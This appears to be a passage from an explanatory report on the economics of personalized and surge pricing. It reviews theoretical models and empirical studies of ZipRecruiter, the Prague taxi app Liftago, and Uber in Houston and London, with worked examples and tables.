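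The six people who would pay only $1 gain nothing from either version, since they pay exactly what the song is worth to them. The higher-value buyers who share a group with them benefit, because the seller cannot see that they would pay more and so charges them the low price too.

A profit-seeking seller has no reason to create the two mixed groups, because it earns no more from them than it would with no data. Sorting everyone by willingness to pay earns it $12 more, and the methods companies use to set personal prices all move them toward that sorted row of the table. Buyers get their best outcome only if someone other than the seller controls the data and deliberately makes it less precise.

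Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, suggests that the mixed groups might be built by a platform that decides which customer traits its sellers can see, a data broker, or a privacy regulator. But they would need to know how many people would pay $1, $2 and $3, and Tekdir points out that they usually know the range of values at most. A platform that earns commission on its sellers' revenue also may not want the outcome that is best for buyers.

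Customers could also choose their own group, as some data rules increasingly allow. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination*, study groupings in which no customer would gain by switching groups. In all of them, the seller earns the same profit as under a uniform price, and no buyer is worse off. The two mixed groups meet this condition. If a $3 buyer moved from the second group to the first to get the $1 price, the first group would have five $3 buyers, and its most profitable price would rise to $3.

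*Screening and Segmenting* (2024), which studies sellers that vary quality as well as price, concludes that blanket restrictions on dividing up a market may harm consumers. The case of the 18 buyers shows how that could happen, and also that the harm from a ban depends on who was dividing the market. In most markets today, the seller does this.

### Two sellers who both know the customer

The value of the data would change if a second company had idle cars on Ana's corner. The economists Thisse and Vives showed in 1988 that personalized pricing can help every customer when companies compete this way. In *Personalized Pricing and Competition* (2024), Rhodes and Zhou restate the 1988 model and determine how far its result extends.

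In the model, customers live evenly spaced along a street with a shop at each end. Suppose the street is ten blocks long, the shops are pharmacies, and walking a block costs a customer $1. The item they sell costs the pharmacies nothing and is worth $20 to every customer, before subtracting the cost of the walk.

If each pharmacy must charge everyone the same price, both settle on $10. With one customer per block, a pharmacy that cut its price by $1 would gain about $5 from customers in the half block just beyond the middle of the street. It would also lose $1 on each of the five customers it already had, so the cut wouldn't raise its profit.

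With personal prices, a pharmacy can offer a distant customer a discount without giving one to customers nearby. Suppose a customer lives two blocks from the first pharmacy and eight from the second. The second pharmacy will go as low as zero to win her, so the first can charge her at most $6, which is what avoiding the six extra blocks is worth to her. A customer four blocks from the first pharmacy pays $2. Only someone living at a pharmacy's door still pays $10, and the average price is $5.

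Everyone gains in this version because customers are spread evenly along the street. If more of them live near the middle, a price cut wins over more people, so competition pushes the uniform price down. Suppose the number of customers per block rises steadily from zero at either end to a peak in the center. The uniform price is then $5. Personalized prices depend only on where a customer lives, so someone two blocks from a pharmacy still pays $6. A quarter of customers pay more under personalized pricing, although the average price falls to about $3.33.

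Distance in the model can stand for any preference, such as loyalty to a brand. People who like two products about equally get low personal prices, and people with a strong favorite get high ones. Richer customers therefore don't always pay more. Rhodes and Zhou point out that someone who would pay a lot for either of two products gets a low price, because both companies compete for the sale.

Personalized pricing provably benefits buyers as a group and hurts companies if everyone would have bought from one company or another at a uniform price. The proof needs a technical condition, which ensures that customers with weak preferences outnumber those with strong ones. But if the uniform price would leave enough people without the product, buyers can lose from personalized pricing and companies can gain.

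The street example shows this if the item is worth $8 instead of $20. The pharmacies' best uniform price is then $4, and nobody will walk more than four blocks at that price, so people on the middle two blocks go without. Under personalized pricing, everyone buys. But someone who lives one block from the first pharmacy would never walk nine blocks to the other for an item worth $8, so the first pharmacy faces no competition for her and charges her $7, which is all the item is worth to her after the walk.

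| Value of the item | Pricing | Share who buy | Pharmacies' profit from ten customers | Ten customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Uniform, $10 | 100% | $100 | $75 |
| $20 | Personal, $0 to $10 | 100% | $50 | $125 |
| $8 | Uniform, $4 | 80% | $32 | $16 |
| $8 | Personal, $0 to $8 | 100% | $46 | $9 |

In the $8 case, sales and total welfare both rise. The people in the middle of the street gain, but customers within three blocks of a pharmacy lose more than the others gain.

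Rhodes and Zhou simulated two competing companies under several assumptions about how tastes vary. Charging people different prices began to hurt buyers as a group once the uniform price excluded 18% to 29% of them, depending on the assumption. The companies began to gain when it excluded 11% to 18%, so there is a range in which both buyers and companies do better. Under one further assumption, that valuations follow an exponential distribution, buyers lose whenever the uniform price excludes anyone.

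Higher production costs have the same effect. When costs rise, companies that charge everyone the same price absorb some of the increase. A personal price is the company's cost plus however much more the customer values its product than the next best one, so the customer pays the whole increase. As costs keep rising, more people find only one product worth buying at a price that covers its cost, which puts them in the same position as the customer one block from the pharmacy.

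The technology lobby group CCIA cites Rhodes and Zhou in defense of personalized grocery prices, on the grounds that nearly everyone buys groceries. This stretches the result, because although nearly everyone buys food, many people skip a particular item at its usual price. Competition also doesn't protect a household that can reach only one shop, however many shops there are elsewhere in the city.

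In the model, every company also has complete information about every customer. Rhodes and Zhou find that when only some companies have this data, consumers can be worse off than when all or none have it. They suggest that requiring the better-informed company to share its data, or forbidding it to personalize prices, would sometimes help consumers. *Using Information to Amplify Competition* (2020) similarly finds that the division of a competitive market that is best for consumers is one that all the companies can see. A privacy rule that let the largest company keep customer data but denied it to rivals could therefore raise prices.

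Lower profits might eventually drive some companies out and weaken the competition that had brought prices down. Rhodes and Zhou find that if companies can enter and leave freely, personalized pricing leads to the number of companies that is best for total welfare, and consumers still gain.

### Paying for a mistake

All these calculations treat willingness to pay as a measure of what the buyer gets. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, objects that it also reflects the buyer's mistakes. Suppose two people will each go to the gym once a month. The first knows this, but the second expects to go every week, so he will pay more for a membership that does him no more good than it does the first. A company that sets prices from purchase records will charge him more, and it doesn't need to know that he is mistaken.

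Mistakes about price work the same way. In one of Bar-Gill's examples, a credit card has a $50 annual fee and a $25 charge for each late payment. A customer who values the card at $60 will pay late twice, so it will cost her $100. If she expects never to be late, she signs up and loses $40. The economists Heidhues and Kőszegi reached a related conclusion in 2017 about banks, which could set higher overdraft fees for customers who underestimate how often they will overdraw.

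A perfectly informed monopolist can at most take the whole surplus of buyers who judge a product's value correctly, but it can leave buyers who overestimate that value worse off than if they had bought nothing. The output test also stops working. Suppose a gym membership costs $100 to provide and is worth $50 to a customer who thinks it is worth $400. She doesn't join at a uniform price of $500, but if the gym offers her a personal price of $400, she joins and loses $350 while the gym makes $300. Sales rise by one, but total welfare falls by $50.

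Defenders of personalized pricing can reply that it also lowers prices for people who doubt that the product is worth much. Bar-Gill's appendix supports part of this reply. Some people underestimate a product's value to them. This may happen with health insurance, because people tend to underestimate their future medical costs. If a seller charges them what they think the product is worth, they pay less than its real value and gain the difference.

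Whether the wary customers' gain makes up for the optimists' losses depends on what the uniform price would have been. Suppose the membership costs $100 to provide and is really worth $300 to everyone, but optimists think it is worth $500 and wary customers think $200.

| Customers | Best uniform price | Buyers' surplus at that price | Buyers' surplus at personal prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimist, one wary | $500 | −$200 | −$100 |
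| One optimist, four wary | $200 | $500 | $200 |
| One optimist, one wary who is right that it is worth $200 | $500 | −$200 | −$200 |

In the first row, the uniform price already exploited the optimist and shut out the wary customer, so personalized pricing can only help the buyers. In the second, there are enough wary customers to keep the uniform price at $200, which protects the optimist. Personalized pricing removes that protection and gives the wary customers nothing they didn't already have. In the last row, the wary customer's doubts are correct, so personalized pricing charges her exactly what the membership is worth to her, and she has no gain to offset the optimist's loss.

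The reply therefore holds when the uniform price would have priced out the wary, they would have benefited from buying, and their gains exceed any extra losses among the optimists. A personal price can also help people who hold back because they are short of money. If a membership would bring someone $300 of benefit but she can spare only $200, a personal price of $200 leaves her better off.

Bar-Gill expects buyers to overestimate a product's value more often than they underestimate it, because sellers have reason to encourage overestimates and correct underestimates. But competitors may have a reason to point out an overestimate, and people who overspend on one thing have less left to overspend on another. Competition also limits the harm by keeping the price near cost, whatever buyers believe. Someone who overestimates the value of a gym membership loses nothing by the mistake if the membership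 is worth $300 and the price is $100.

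## What happened to buyers when personalized prices were tested?

In theory, personalized pricing can leave buyers better or worse off, depending on the market. Dubé and Misra tested it on ZipRecruiter customers in 2015, and another team simulated personalized fares using records from a Prague taxi app. Both found that most buyers would pay less than under the most profitable uniform price, but that buyers as a group would lose. The losses look much larger when measured against the prices buyers had been paying.

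### ZipRecruiter's customers

ZipRecruiter is free for job seekers and charges employers a monthly subscription. The study covered new customers that typically had fewer than 50 employees and wanted to fill one to three jobs. Their standard price was $99 a month. Before seeing a price, each employer filled in a form about the company and the job, including the state, the type of company and whether the job came with medical insurance.

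For a month, 7,867 of these employers each saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. At $99, 24% subscribed, compared with 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. Doubling the price from $99 to $199 cut sales by only about a quarter. An extra customer cost ZipRecruiter almost nothing to serve, so it could have earned far more by charging everyone a higher price.

Dubé and Misra used these results to fit a demand model, in which the chance that an employer subscribes at price *p* is

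e^(*a* + *bp*) / (1 + e^(*a* + *bp*))

Here *a* reflects how attractive the service would be if it were free, and *b*, which is normally negative, reflects how strongly a higher price deters the employer. Both depend on the employer's answers, which the researchers coded as 133 yes-or-no traits. They then used a statistical method called the lasso to discard traits that did little to improve the predictions.

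The average *b* was about −0.006. An employer with that value and an *a* of −0.5 has a 25% chance of subscribing at $99, and the most profitable price to charge it is about $198. If *b* is −0.003 instead, the most profitable price doubles to about $395.

According to the model, the best uniform price was $327. It would raise profit per prospective customer by 55%, from $25.09 to $39.01, even though only half as many employers would subscribe. Personal prices would raise profit by another 19%, to $46.57. They ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter were above $399, the highest price in the experiment. ZipRecruiter's managers were unwilling to go above $499, and that cap would reduce the gain from 19% to 8%.

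A second experiment that autumn tested the model on 5,315 new employers. About a quarter saw a price of $99, another quarter saw $249, and the rest saw a personal price of at most $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices, close to the model's predictions. Personal prices earned 10% more than the uniform $249 price, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069). ZipRecruiter never charged $327 or any price in the thousands, so the 55% and 19% gains remain predictions.

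### What the employers gained and lost

The experiments couldn't measure consumer surplus directly, so the surplus figures come from the demand model.

| Pricing | Share who subscribe | Profit per prospective customer | Consumer surplus per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $327 | 12% | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal, no cap | 12% | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal, capped at $499 | 13% | $42.21 | $93.28 |

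Without the cap, buyers lose about $24 per prospective customer and ZipRecruiter gains less than $8, so total welfare falls. With the cap, buyers lose about $2 and the company gains about $3. In both cases, about 63% of employers would pay less than $327. Buyers lose much more without the cap because a minority of employers would face very high prices.

The estimates are least reliable for that minority, because nobody had tested how employers respond to prices above $399. About 6% of the model's estimates implied that a higher price wouldn't reduce demand, and the researchers had to override them. Two alternative neural-network models also predicted a fall in total consumer surplus, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

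Dubé and Misra also tried averages that give more weight to buyers with little surplus. Suppose one buyer has a surplus of $90 and another has $10, and personalized prices change these to $60 and $20. The ordinary average falls from $50 to $40. The geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two surpluses) rises from $30 to about $35. The harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to the smaller surplus, rises from $18 to $30.

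At ZipRecruiter, uncapped personal prices lowered buyers' average surplus by 25% compared with the $327 price. They raised the geometric mean by 1% and the harmonic mean by 39%, both of which give more weight to buyers with little surplus. Personal prices are therefore better only for someone who gives those buyers almost as much extra weight as the geometric mean does. Buyers with little surplus get little out of the service, but they aren't necessarily poor. Small companies and those hiring part-time staff tended to get lower prices, while employers offering full-time jobs with good benefits tended to get higher ones.

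The buyers in this study were companies, although the technology lobby group CCIA cites it as showing that "more than 60 percent of individual consumers" pay less under personalized pricing. A company's willingness to pay depends on how badly it needs staff, while a household's willingness to pay also depends on its income. The general pattern should carry over to households, because any seller using this method charges more to buyers who are less sensitive to price, but the percentages may be very different. Dubé and Misra cite a 2015 study by Shiller in which personal prices based on demographics alone would have raised Netflix's profit by only 0.8%.

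### More data, less surplus?

If personal data lets a seller raise prices, taking some of it away might help buyers. To test this, Dubé and Misra sorted the form's questions into six groups: state, job category, benefits, employment type, company type and number of openings. They then calculated the best personal prices, without the cap, for 62 combinations of these groups.

Every combination of data groups left buyers with less total surplus than the $327 uniform price. Buyers kept the most, 87% of their surplus, when prices used only employment type and number of openings. The worst combination left them with about 70%. Using all six groups left them with 75%, so some restrictions on data would have made buyers worse off. For example, prices based on benefits alone left buyers almost $1 worse off per prospective customer than prices that also used company type and number of openings.

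This can happen when a seller has limited data and puts a price-sensitive buyer in the wrong group. If the seller knows only that a company offers medical insurance, it may assume the company is willing to pay a high price. If it also learns that the company is small, it may lower the price.

Even so, buyers' surplus tended to fall as the company used more traits, and using state or job category was especially harmful. Bergemann and colleagues had proved that some way of grouping buyers can leave them better off than a uniform price, but none of the 62 combinations of traits did. A rule that removes one kind of data could therefore leave buyers worse off, but buyers as a group would have done best if ZipRecruiter had used none of these traits to set prices.

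### Taxi fares in Prague

On Liftago, the Prague taxi app, drivers set the fares. When a rider requests a trip, the app typically contacts four nearby drivers, who bid for it. The rider sees each driver's price, waiting time, car and rating, then picks one or turns them all down. Liftago keeps 10% of the fare.

Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, studied 1.9 million taxi requests and 5.2 million bids from 2016 to 2018. They used riders' repeated choices to estimate how much each one minded paying more and waiting longer. For example, a rider who pays an extra $1 for a taxi that comes five minutes sooner values that time at $12 an hour or more. Riders valued their time at about $14 an hour on average, and the top quarter valued theirs about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter.

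The researchers also estimated each driver's costs from the bids. A driver who bids higher earns more from winning but is less likely to win. Once the researchers knew how quickly the chance of winning fell as bids rose, they could calculate the cost that would make each bid the driver's best choice. This cost includes the value of other work the driver gives up by taking the trip.

The rest of the study is a simulation, and no rider paid a personal fare. For the most common route, between 7 p.m. and midnight, the researchers calculated what would happen if Liftago set fares and drivers' pay itself instead of using the auction. The uniform fare could vary with drivers' costs but not with the rider. The personal fare also depended on the rider's sensitivity to price and waiting.

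| Who sets the fare, and how | Requests that become rides | Average fare | Rider surplus | Driver profit | Platform profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, by auction | 62.6% | $6.18 | $1.109 million | $1.093 million | $0.417 million |
| Platform, uniform | 47.1% | $6.63 | $0.739 million | $0.259 million | $1.171 million |
| Platform, personal | 50.5% | $6.57 | $0.722 million | $0.293 million | $1.262 million |
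| Platform, by waiting time | 47.8% | $6.51 | $0.751 million | $0.249 million | $1.179 million |

Most of the harm comes from ending the auction. When Liftago sets a uniform fare instead, rider surplus falls by a third and driver profit by about three-quarters, while Liftago's own profit nearly triples. It needs no personal data to do this, because setting the fare lets it charge riders more and pay drivers less.

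Switching from the uniform fare to personal fares lowers rider surplus by another 2 to 3%, but raises driver profit by 13%, the platform's profit by 8%, and total welfare by about 5%. Total welfare is still 13% lower than under the auction. Even though rider surplus falls overall, 62.5% of riders are better off than under the uniform fare. Surplus nearly triples for the riders who are most sensitive to both price and waiting, and falls by half for those who are least sensitive to both.

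The simulation assumes that drivers wouldn't leave the platform. That is plausible for Liftago, whose drivers spent about an hour a day on its trips and earned most of their money elsewhere. On a larger platform, a pay cut this big would probably make many drivers leave, according to Microeconomic Insights, and the platform would gain less from it.

### Charging for a shorter wait

An app can also show every rider the same choices and charge more for a taxi two minutes away than for one ten minutes away. Riders in a hurry pick the faster taxi, so the app doesn't need any data on their past behavior. Lyft's "wait and save" discount works this way.

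In the simulation, impersonal pricing by waiting time raised the platform's profit by 0.72% over the uniform fare. That was about 95% of the 0.76% gain from personal fares based only on how much each rider minded waiting. But personal fares that also used each rider's price sensitivity raised profit by 7.82%. Pricing by waiting time achieved only about 9% of that gain and about a tenth of the corresponding increase in total welfare.

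Microeconomic Insights overstates the case when it suggests that pricing by waiting time can reproduce much of the gain from using more personal data. Offering a choice of waiting times separates hurried riders from patient ones, but it doesn't reveal who would pay more for a taxi regardless of the wait. That limit benefits riders, whose surplus was 1.65% higher with pricing by waiting time than under the uniform fare. This was their highest surplus under any fares the platform set, though still about a third lower than under the auction. Drivers earned about 4% less than under the uniform fare.

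### The comparison price

In both studies, the harm to buyers depends heavily on what they would otherwise have paid.

| Personal prices | Compared with | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| ZipRecruiter, no cap | The original $99 price | −47% |
| ZipRecruiter, no cap | The best uniform price, $327 | −25% |
| ZipRecruiter, capped at $499 | The $249 tested in the second experiment | −11% |
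| ZipRecruiter, capped at $499 | The best uniform price, $327 | −2% |
| Liftago | Driver auction | −35% |
| Liftago | The platform's uniform fare | −2% |

The 47% figure comes from the 2021 version of the paper, in which Dubé and Misra estimate a 23% loss compared with the best uniform price. Together, the two figures imply that raising everyone's price from $99 to the best uniform price would have cost buyers about 31% of their surplus. As in Prague, most of the harm came from the seller using its market power more fully, before it personalized any prices.

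The share of buyers who gain also depends on which price the personal prices are compared with. Most employers would pay less than $327, but all would pay more than $99, since the lowest personal price was $126. Soon after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249. The median personal price was $277, so more than half of employers would have paid more than $249. In Prague, personal fares were lower than auction fares only near the bottom of the range. The 10th percentile fell from $5.60 to $5.42, but the 25th rose from $5.76 to $5.86.

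A ban on personalized pricing should be judged by comparing personalized prices with the uniform price the company would charge under the ban. By that measure, a ban might have done little for Liftago's riders, because the platform could still have ended the auction. The original price is a better comparison for showing how customers fare when a company starts using pricing software, because the company may also learn to raise everyone's price.

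Both studies found that the buyers least sensitive to price lost the most. Neither shows how many of them were well off and how many had no good alternative.

Two papers propose ways to measure the harm from prices that companies have already charged. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) calculates the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus consistent with the observed market data. If the whole range is below zero, buyers must have lost, whatever the exact shape of demand. *Beyond Demand Estimation* (Bian, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to audit targeted prices without first estimating a demand curve.

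### Shoppers who hold out

The employers had good reason to fill in ZipRecruiter's form honestly, because the company also used their answers to find suitable candidates. Liftago's riders made their choices when those choices didn't affect their later fares. If riders learned that taking the fast taxi today would raise next week's fare, some would take the slow one.

*Bargaining with Algorithms* (Porat, 2024) tested this kind of behavior in an online experiment with 1,207 people. Participants could buy a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds. The price started at $7, rose by $1 after a purchase, and fell by $1 after a refusal. One participant in ten received the result of a randomly chosen round for real.

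Suppose the card is worth $8 to someone who plays two rounds. If she buys at $7, she gains $1, then nothing in the next round, when the price rises to $8. If she refuses, the price falls to $6, and she can buy the card in the next round and gain $2. She therefore does better by refusing the first offer, even though the card is worth more than $7 to her.

Participants learned that a round was their last only when it began, so Porat could compare people who had a reason to hold out with people who didn't. The two groups behaved alike in the first round. In the second, after they had seen the price change, 45% of those who knew it was their last round bought the card, compared with about 29% of those expecting more rounds. In another group that was told at the start that their choices could affect later prices, only 25% bought it.

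Many of the refused offers were worth accepting. After the last round, participants stated the most they would pay for the card, under rules that gave them no reason to lie. Among people offered the card at or below that amount in round two, 55% of those told about the pricing turned it down. The figure was 24% for people who hadn't been told and knew they were in their last round. The uninformed group had nothing to gain by refusing, so some of the refusals in both groups were probably mistakes or reflected inaccurate valuations.

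Participants in two more groups could stop the algorithm from using a decision about whether to buy, either by blocking its collection beforehand or by erasing the record afterward. Doing so kept the next price unchanged. The best strategy was to hide purchases and reveal refusals, and participants were on average about 14 percentage points less likely to let the algorithm use a decision to buy than a decision not to buy.

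Ordinary shoppers would find this much harder, because the experiment had a one-sentence disclosure and a price that responded to only one kind of behavior. Porat also excluded the 24% of participants who failed a comprehension test. Most of the experiment's hypotheses came from a theory Porat set out in 2022. In the published version, *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms* (2026), Porat argues that requiring sellers to disclose such pricing may lower total welfare, while rights to withhold or erase data could raise it.

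The surplus figures for ZipRecruiter and Liftago leave out the effort people put into hiding information about themselves and the purchases they give up to keep later prices low. ZipRecruiter's test of personal prices also lasted only three weeks and covered only new customers, so it couldn't show how buyers would react after months of personal prices or how the company might use their data later.

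### Customers who walk out

Some people object to personal prices even when their own price stays the same. *Consumer Behavior under Benevolent Price Discrimination* (Erlei, Brenig and Engelbrecht, 2024) reports six online experiments with 3,951 people. Participants chose between two stores selling the same product. One store gave a discount to low-income buyers who couldn't afford the regular price. Everyone else paid the regular price at both stores.

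In the first three experiments, 30 to 40% of participants consistently avoided the store with the discount. It made little difference whether the income gap came from luck or from performance on a task. In the versions with repeated purchases, participants had to pay to switch stores, but the fee was worth only 3 cents. Many real shops, however, offer student or senior discounts without driving other customers away.

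If a company's customers react like this, personalized prices will earn it less than a demand model predicts, and the people who leave may get a worse deal elsewhere. ZipRecruiter's managers set the $499 cap mainly because they feared this kind of ill will. The cap reduced the predicted loss to buyers from 25% to 2%.

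## Who gains and who loses from surge pricing?

When fares surge, some people wait or take the bus, which leaves the scarce cars to those who will pay more. Some drivers also head for the area because trips there pay better. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, whether the riders gained as a group depended largely on whether the higher fare brought out a second car. That example ignores how long a car takes to reach its rider, which matters a great deal.

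### The wild goose chase

Ride-hailing apps usually send a car as soon as someone requests one. When few cars are free, the nearest may be across town, and its driver can spend longer reaching the rider than on the trip itself. *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2017) showed how these long pickups can leave even fewer cars free, which makes later pickups longer still.

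At any moment, each working driver is idle, on the way to a pickup or carrying a passenger. If *L* drivers are working and *I* of them are idle, and if a pickup takes *T* minutes and a trip takes *t* minutes, the drivers can complete

(*L* − *I*) / (*t* + *T*)

trips per minute. Short pickups require plenty of idle cars. In a simple version of the model, halving the pickup time takes four times as many.

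Suppose 100 drivers are working, trips take 15 minutes, and 16 idle cars keep the average pickup at five minutes.

| Idle drivers | Average pickup | Drivers on the way to a pickup | Drivers carrying a passenger | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 minutes | 16 | 59 | 237 |
| 16 | 5 minutes | 21 | 63 | 252 |
| 4 | 10 minutes | 38 | 58 | 230 |
| 1 | 20 minutes | 57 | 42 | 170 |

When only one of 100 drivers is idle, more than half are on their way to pick up a rider, and the group completes a third fewer trips than when 16 are idle. If the fare stays the same, the drivers also earn a third less, and some go home, which makes the shortage worse. A higher fare prevents this by reducing requests before the idle cars run out.

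Uber's records for Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017 fit the theory. For a given number of drivers, trips rose with pickup time up to a point and then fell. When the market got too tight, pickup times, cancellations and the share of customers left without a ride all rose steeply. (Knoepfle worked for Uber.)

A platform that has to charge the same price at all times must set it high enough for the busiest hours. In Castillo and colleagues' simulation, the best single price was at the 92nd percentile of the prices the platform would otherwise choose hour by hour. A ban on surges would therefore raise fares most of the time.

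An app could also turn some requests away, or limit how far it sends cars and make riders queue. The published version of the paper, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing*, concludes that some changes to the matching also prevent wild goose chases, but surge pricing performs better.

### Houston in the spring of 2017

Castillo's *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* estimates how these effects add up for riders, drivers and Uber. The October 2020 draft uses data on about half a million trips in central Houston between March 16 and April 8, 2017. Uber divided the area into hexagons about 400 meters across and recalculated each one's surge multiplier every two minutes. A multiplier of 1.5 raised the base fare by half. About 78% of the people who opened the app saw no surge, and multipliers above 3 were rare.

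In the model, riders decide whether to open the app based on the fares and waits they expect, then whether to request a trip based on the fare and pickup time the app shows. Drivers decide whether to start work based on what they expect to earn, and idle drivers tend to move toward places where earnings are higher. The model then matches riders with nearby drivers much as Uber's software did.

To measure how riders respond to price, Castillo compared people who opened the app in almost identical conditions but saw different fares because the algorithm had rounded one multiplier up and the other down. A 10% higher fare reduced requests by only about 2%. Drivers also responded modestly. If a driver was equally likely to go in any of four directions, an extra $3 of expected earnings in one of them, roughly the effect of a 1.5 multiplier there, raised the chance of going that way from 25% to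 30%. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) found that seeing the surge map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves.

Castillo then simulated uniform pricing in Houston and assumed that Uber would choose the price level best for riders, because its actual fares were at that level. In the October 2020 draft, the resulting multiplier was 1.25 at all hours, so the 78% of people who saw no surge would have faced fares about a quarter higher.

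The estimates changed considerably across versions of the paper. Marginal Revolution's *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019) reproduces the abstract of an early version, and Castillo released two more drafts in 2020 before Econometrica published the article in 2025.

| Effect of surge pricing, as a share of gross revenue | Total welfare | Riders | Drivers | Uber's current profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
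| 2019 draft | +3.66% | +6.52% | −1.63% | −1.18% |
| January 2020 draft | +3.53% | +6.97% | −1.97% | −1.42% |
| October 2020 draft | +1.59% | +5.25% | −1.81% | −1.77% |
| Published, 2025 | +2.15% | +3.57% | −0.98% | −0.50% |

The riders' gain nearly halved between the first version and the last, but riders gained in every version, while drivers and Uber lost. The October 2020 draft equates 1.59% of gross revenue with 19 cents a trip, which implies revenue of about $12 a trip. On that basis, the published estimates imply that riders gain about 43 cents a trip, drivers lose 12 cents and Uber loses 6 cents. Castillo suggests that Uber accepted lower current profits to keep its customers.

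Drivers lose from surge pricing because it lowers average fares. If Uber charged the same average fare with and without surges, surge pricing would help drivers slightly and riders much more. Drivers would save about five times as many minutes per trip as riders, but Castillo values drivers' time at little more than the minimum wage and riders' time at $2.63 a minute on average. Riders would also benefit because scarce cars would go to those willing to pay the most instead of whoever happened to be nearby. But a platform that can surge doesn't need such high fares the rest of the time, and the lower average fare costs drivers more than they gain from shorter waits.

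That $2.63 a minute comes to $158 an hour, more than eleven times the average for taxi riders in Prague. Houston's riders had few alternatives and may often have been in a hurry, but the figure is still surprisingly high. Castillo reports that the main findings hold with a lower value.

Riders at all income levels gained in the published estimates. In the October 2020 draft, low-income riders gained the most because lower average fares matter more to them. The richest roughly broke even because they would be willing to pay more for a shorter wait. Castillo inferred income from the neighborhood where a frequent rider seemed to live, so a poor person in a rich district counts as rich. The averages also combine people who can travel at quiet times with people who can't. A cleaner whose shift always ends during the Friday-night surge could lose even if her income group gains on average.

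Castillo found that the drivers who lose the most from surge pricing are those who work long hours, especially women. Surge pricing raises pay at busy times and lowers it at quiet ones, so someone who drives 50 hours a week, and has to work through quiet hours, does worse than someone who drives only on Friday and Saturday evenings.

The drivers' loss might not last. According to *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, drivers earned more per hour when Uber raised its fares, but they then worked longer and spent more of that time without a passenger. Hourly earnings returned to roughly their old level within about two months. If that also happened after a ban on surges, the higher uniform fare would do little for drivers' hourly pay, and surge pricing would cost them less than Castillo estimated. Castillo estimated how strongly drivers' working hours respond to pay using an experiment in Boston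 that lasted only a week.

Uber also had no rival in Houston at the time, because Lyft had left in 2014 and didn't return until May 2017. Competition might lower fares and make a company more cautious about surging, but it also divides the drivers. In the earlier example, two companies with 50 drivers each would each need 16 idle cars for a five-minute pickup, and together they would complete 204 trips an hour instead of 252. Drivers could avoid this loss by keeping both apps open, but *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* found that they were available on both at once for less than 5% of their idle time.

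Evidence from China is more favorable to drivers. Ming, Tunca and colleagues estimated in *Market Formation, Pricing, and Revenue Sharing in Ride Hailing Services* that surge pricing on the country's largest platform benefited riders, drivers and the company, though surges outside peak hours could hurt riders and the company. Castillo objected that an earlier version lacked data on waiting times, which account for much of what happened in Houston.

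### Full-time drivers in Guangzhou

Another Chinese platform introduced surge pricing in Guangzhou on October 11, 2019, and in nearby Shenzhen two months later. Miao, Deng and colleagues used the gap to compare drivers in the two cities, with data on 17,400 drivers and 4.4 million rides. Christopher Tang, one of the researchers, described the results in the South China Morning Post article *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* The platform paid drivers 80% of every fare and offered no other incentives, so a higher fare always meant higher pay for the trip.

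According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers*, surge pricing brought out about 20% more drivers at peak times. Drivers shifted their hours toward the rush hour, where they had to compete for the surge fares. The average Guangzhou driver earned 7% less per day than drivers in Shenzhen, but made up for it by working 12% more days and earned 13.7% more per week.

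| | Share of drivers | Change in hours | Change in weekly earnings | Implied change in hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time, 1.4 days a week on average | 74% | +17% | +21.3% | about +4% |
| Full-time, more than five days a week | 26% | −2% | −7.8% | about −6% |

The 13.7% average counts every driver equally, although full-timers do far more of the driving. If drivers in both groups earn similar amounts per day, total driver pay rose by only about 5%. Part-timers worked more for a slightly higher hourly rate, while the people who relied on the platform for a living earned less.

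This agrees with Castillo's finding about long hours, and it comes from real earnings instead of a simulation. With only two cities, though, anything else that changed in Guangzhou that autumn could have affected the result, and two months may be too short for drivers to finish adjusting.

### British drivers after 2023

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each British fare, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing what it calls dynamic pricing in London, which sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately, and the rest of the country had it by that summer. London riders had already been paying surge fares for years. The important change for drivers was that a higher fare no longer guaranteed higher pay.

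*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the records that 258 drivers obtained from Uber under data-protection law, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. It compares inflation-adjusted hourly pay in the year before the change with pay in the year after. The study counts working time in two ways and does not deduct fuel, insurance or other costs.

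| Hours counted as work | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

An employment tribunal ruled that time spent waiting for a request counts as work, but Uber doesn't pay for it. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

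Uber's median take rate, the share of a fare it keeps, rose from 25% to 29%, while the mean stayed at 25%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the rider paid. It tended to keep a larger share of expensive trips, which made its share of total fares higher than its mean take rate. For example, if Uber keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £30 fare, its mean take rate is 25%, but it keeps £12 of the £40, or 30%.

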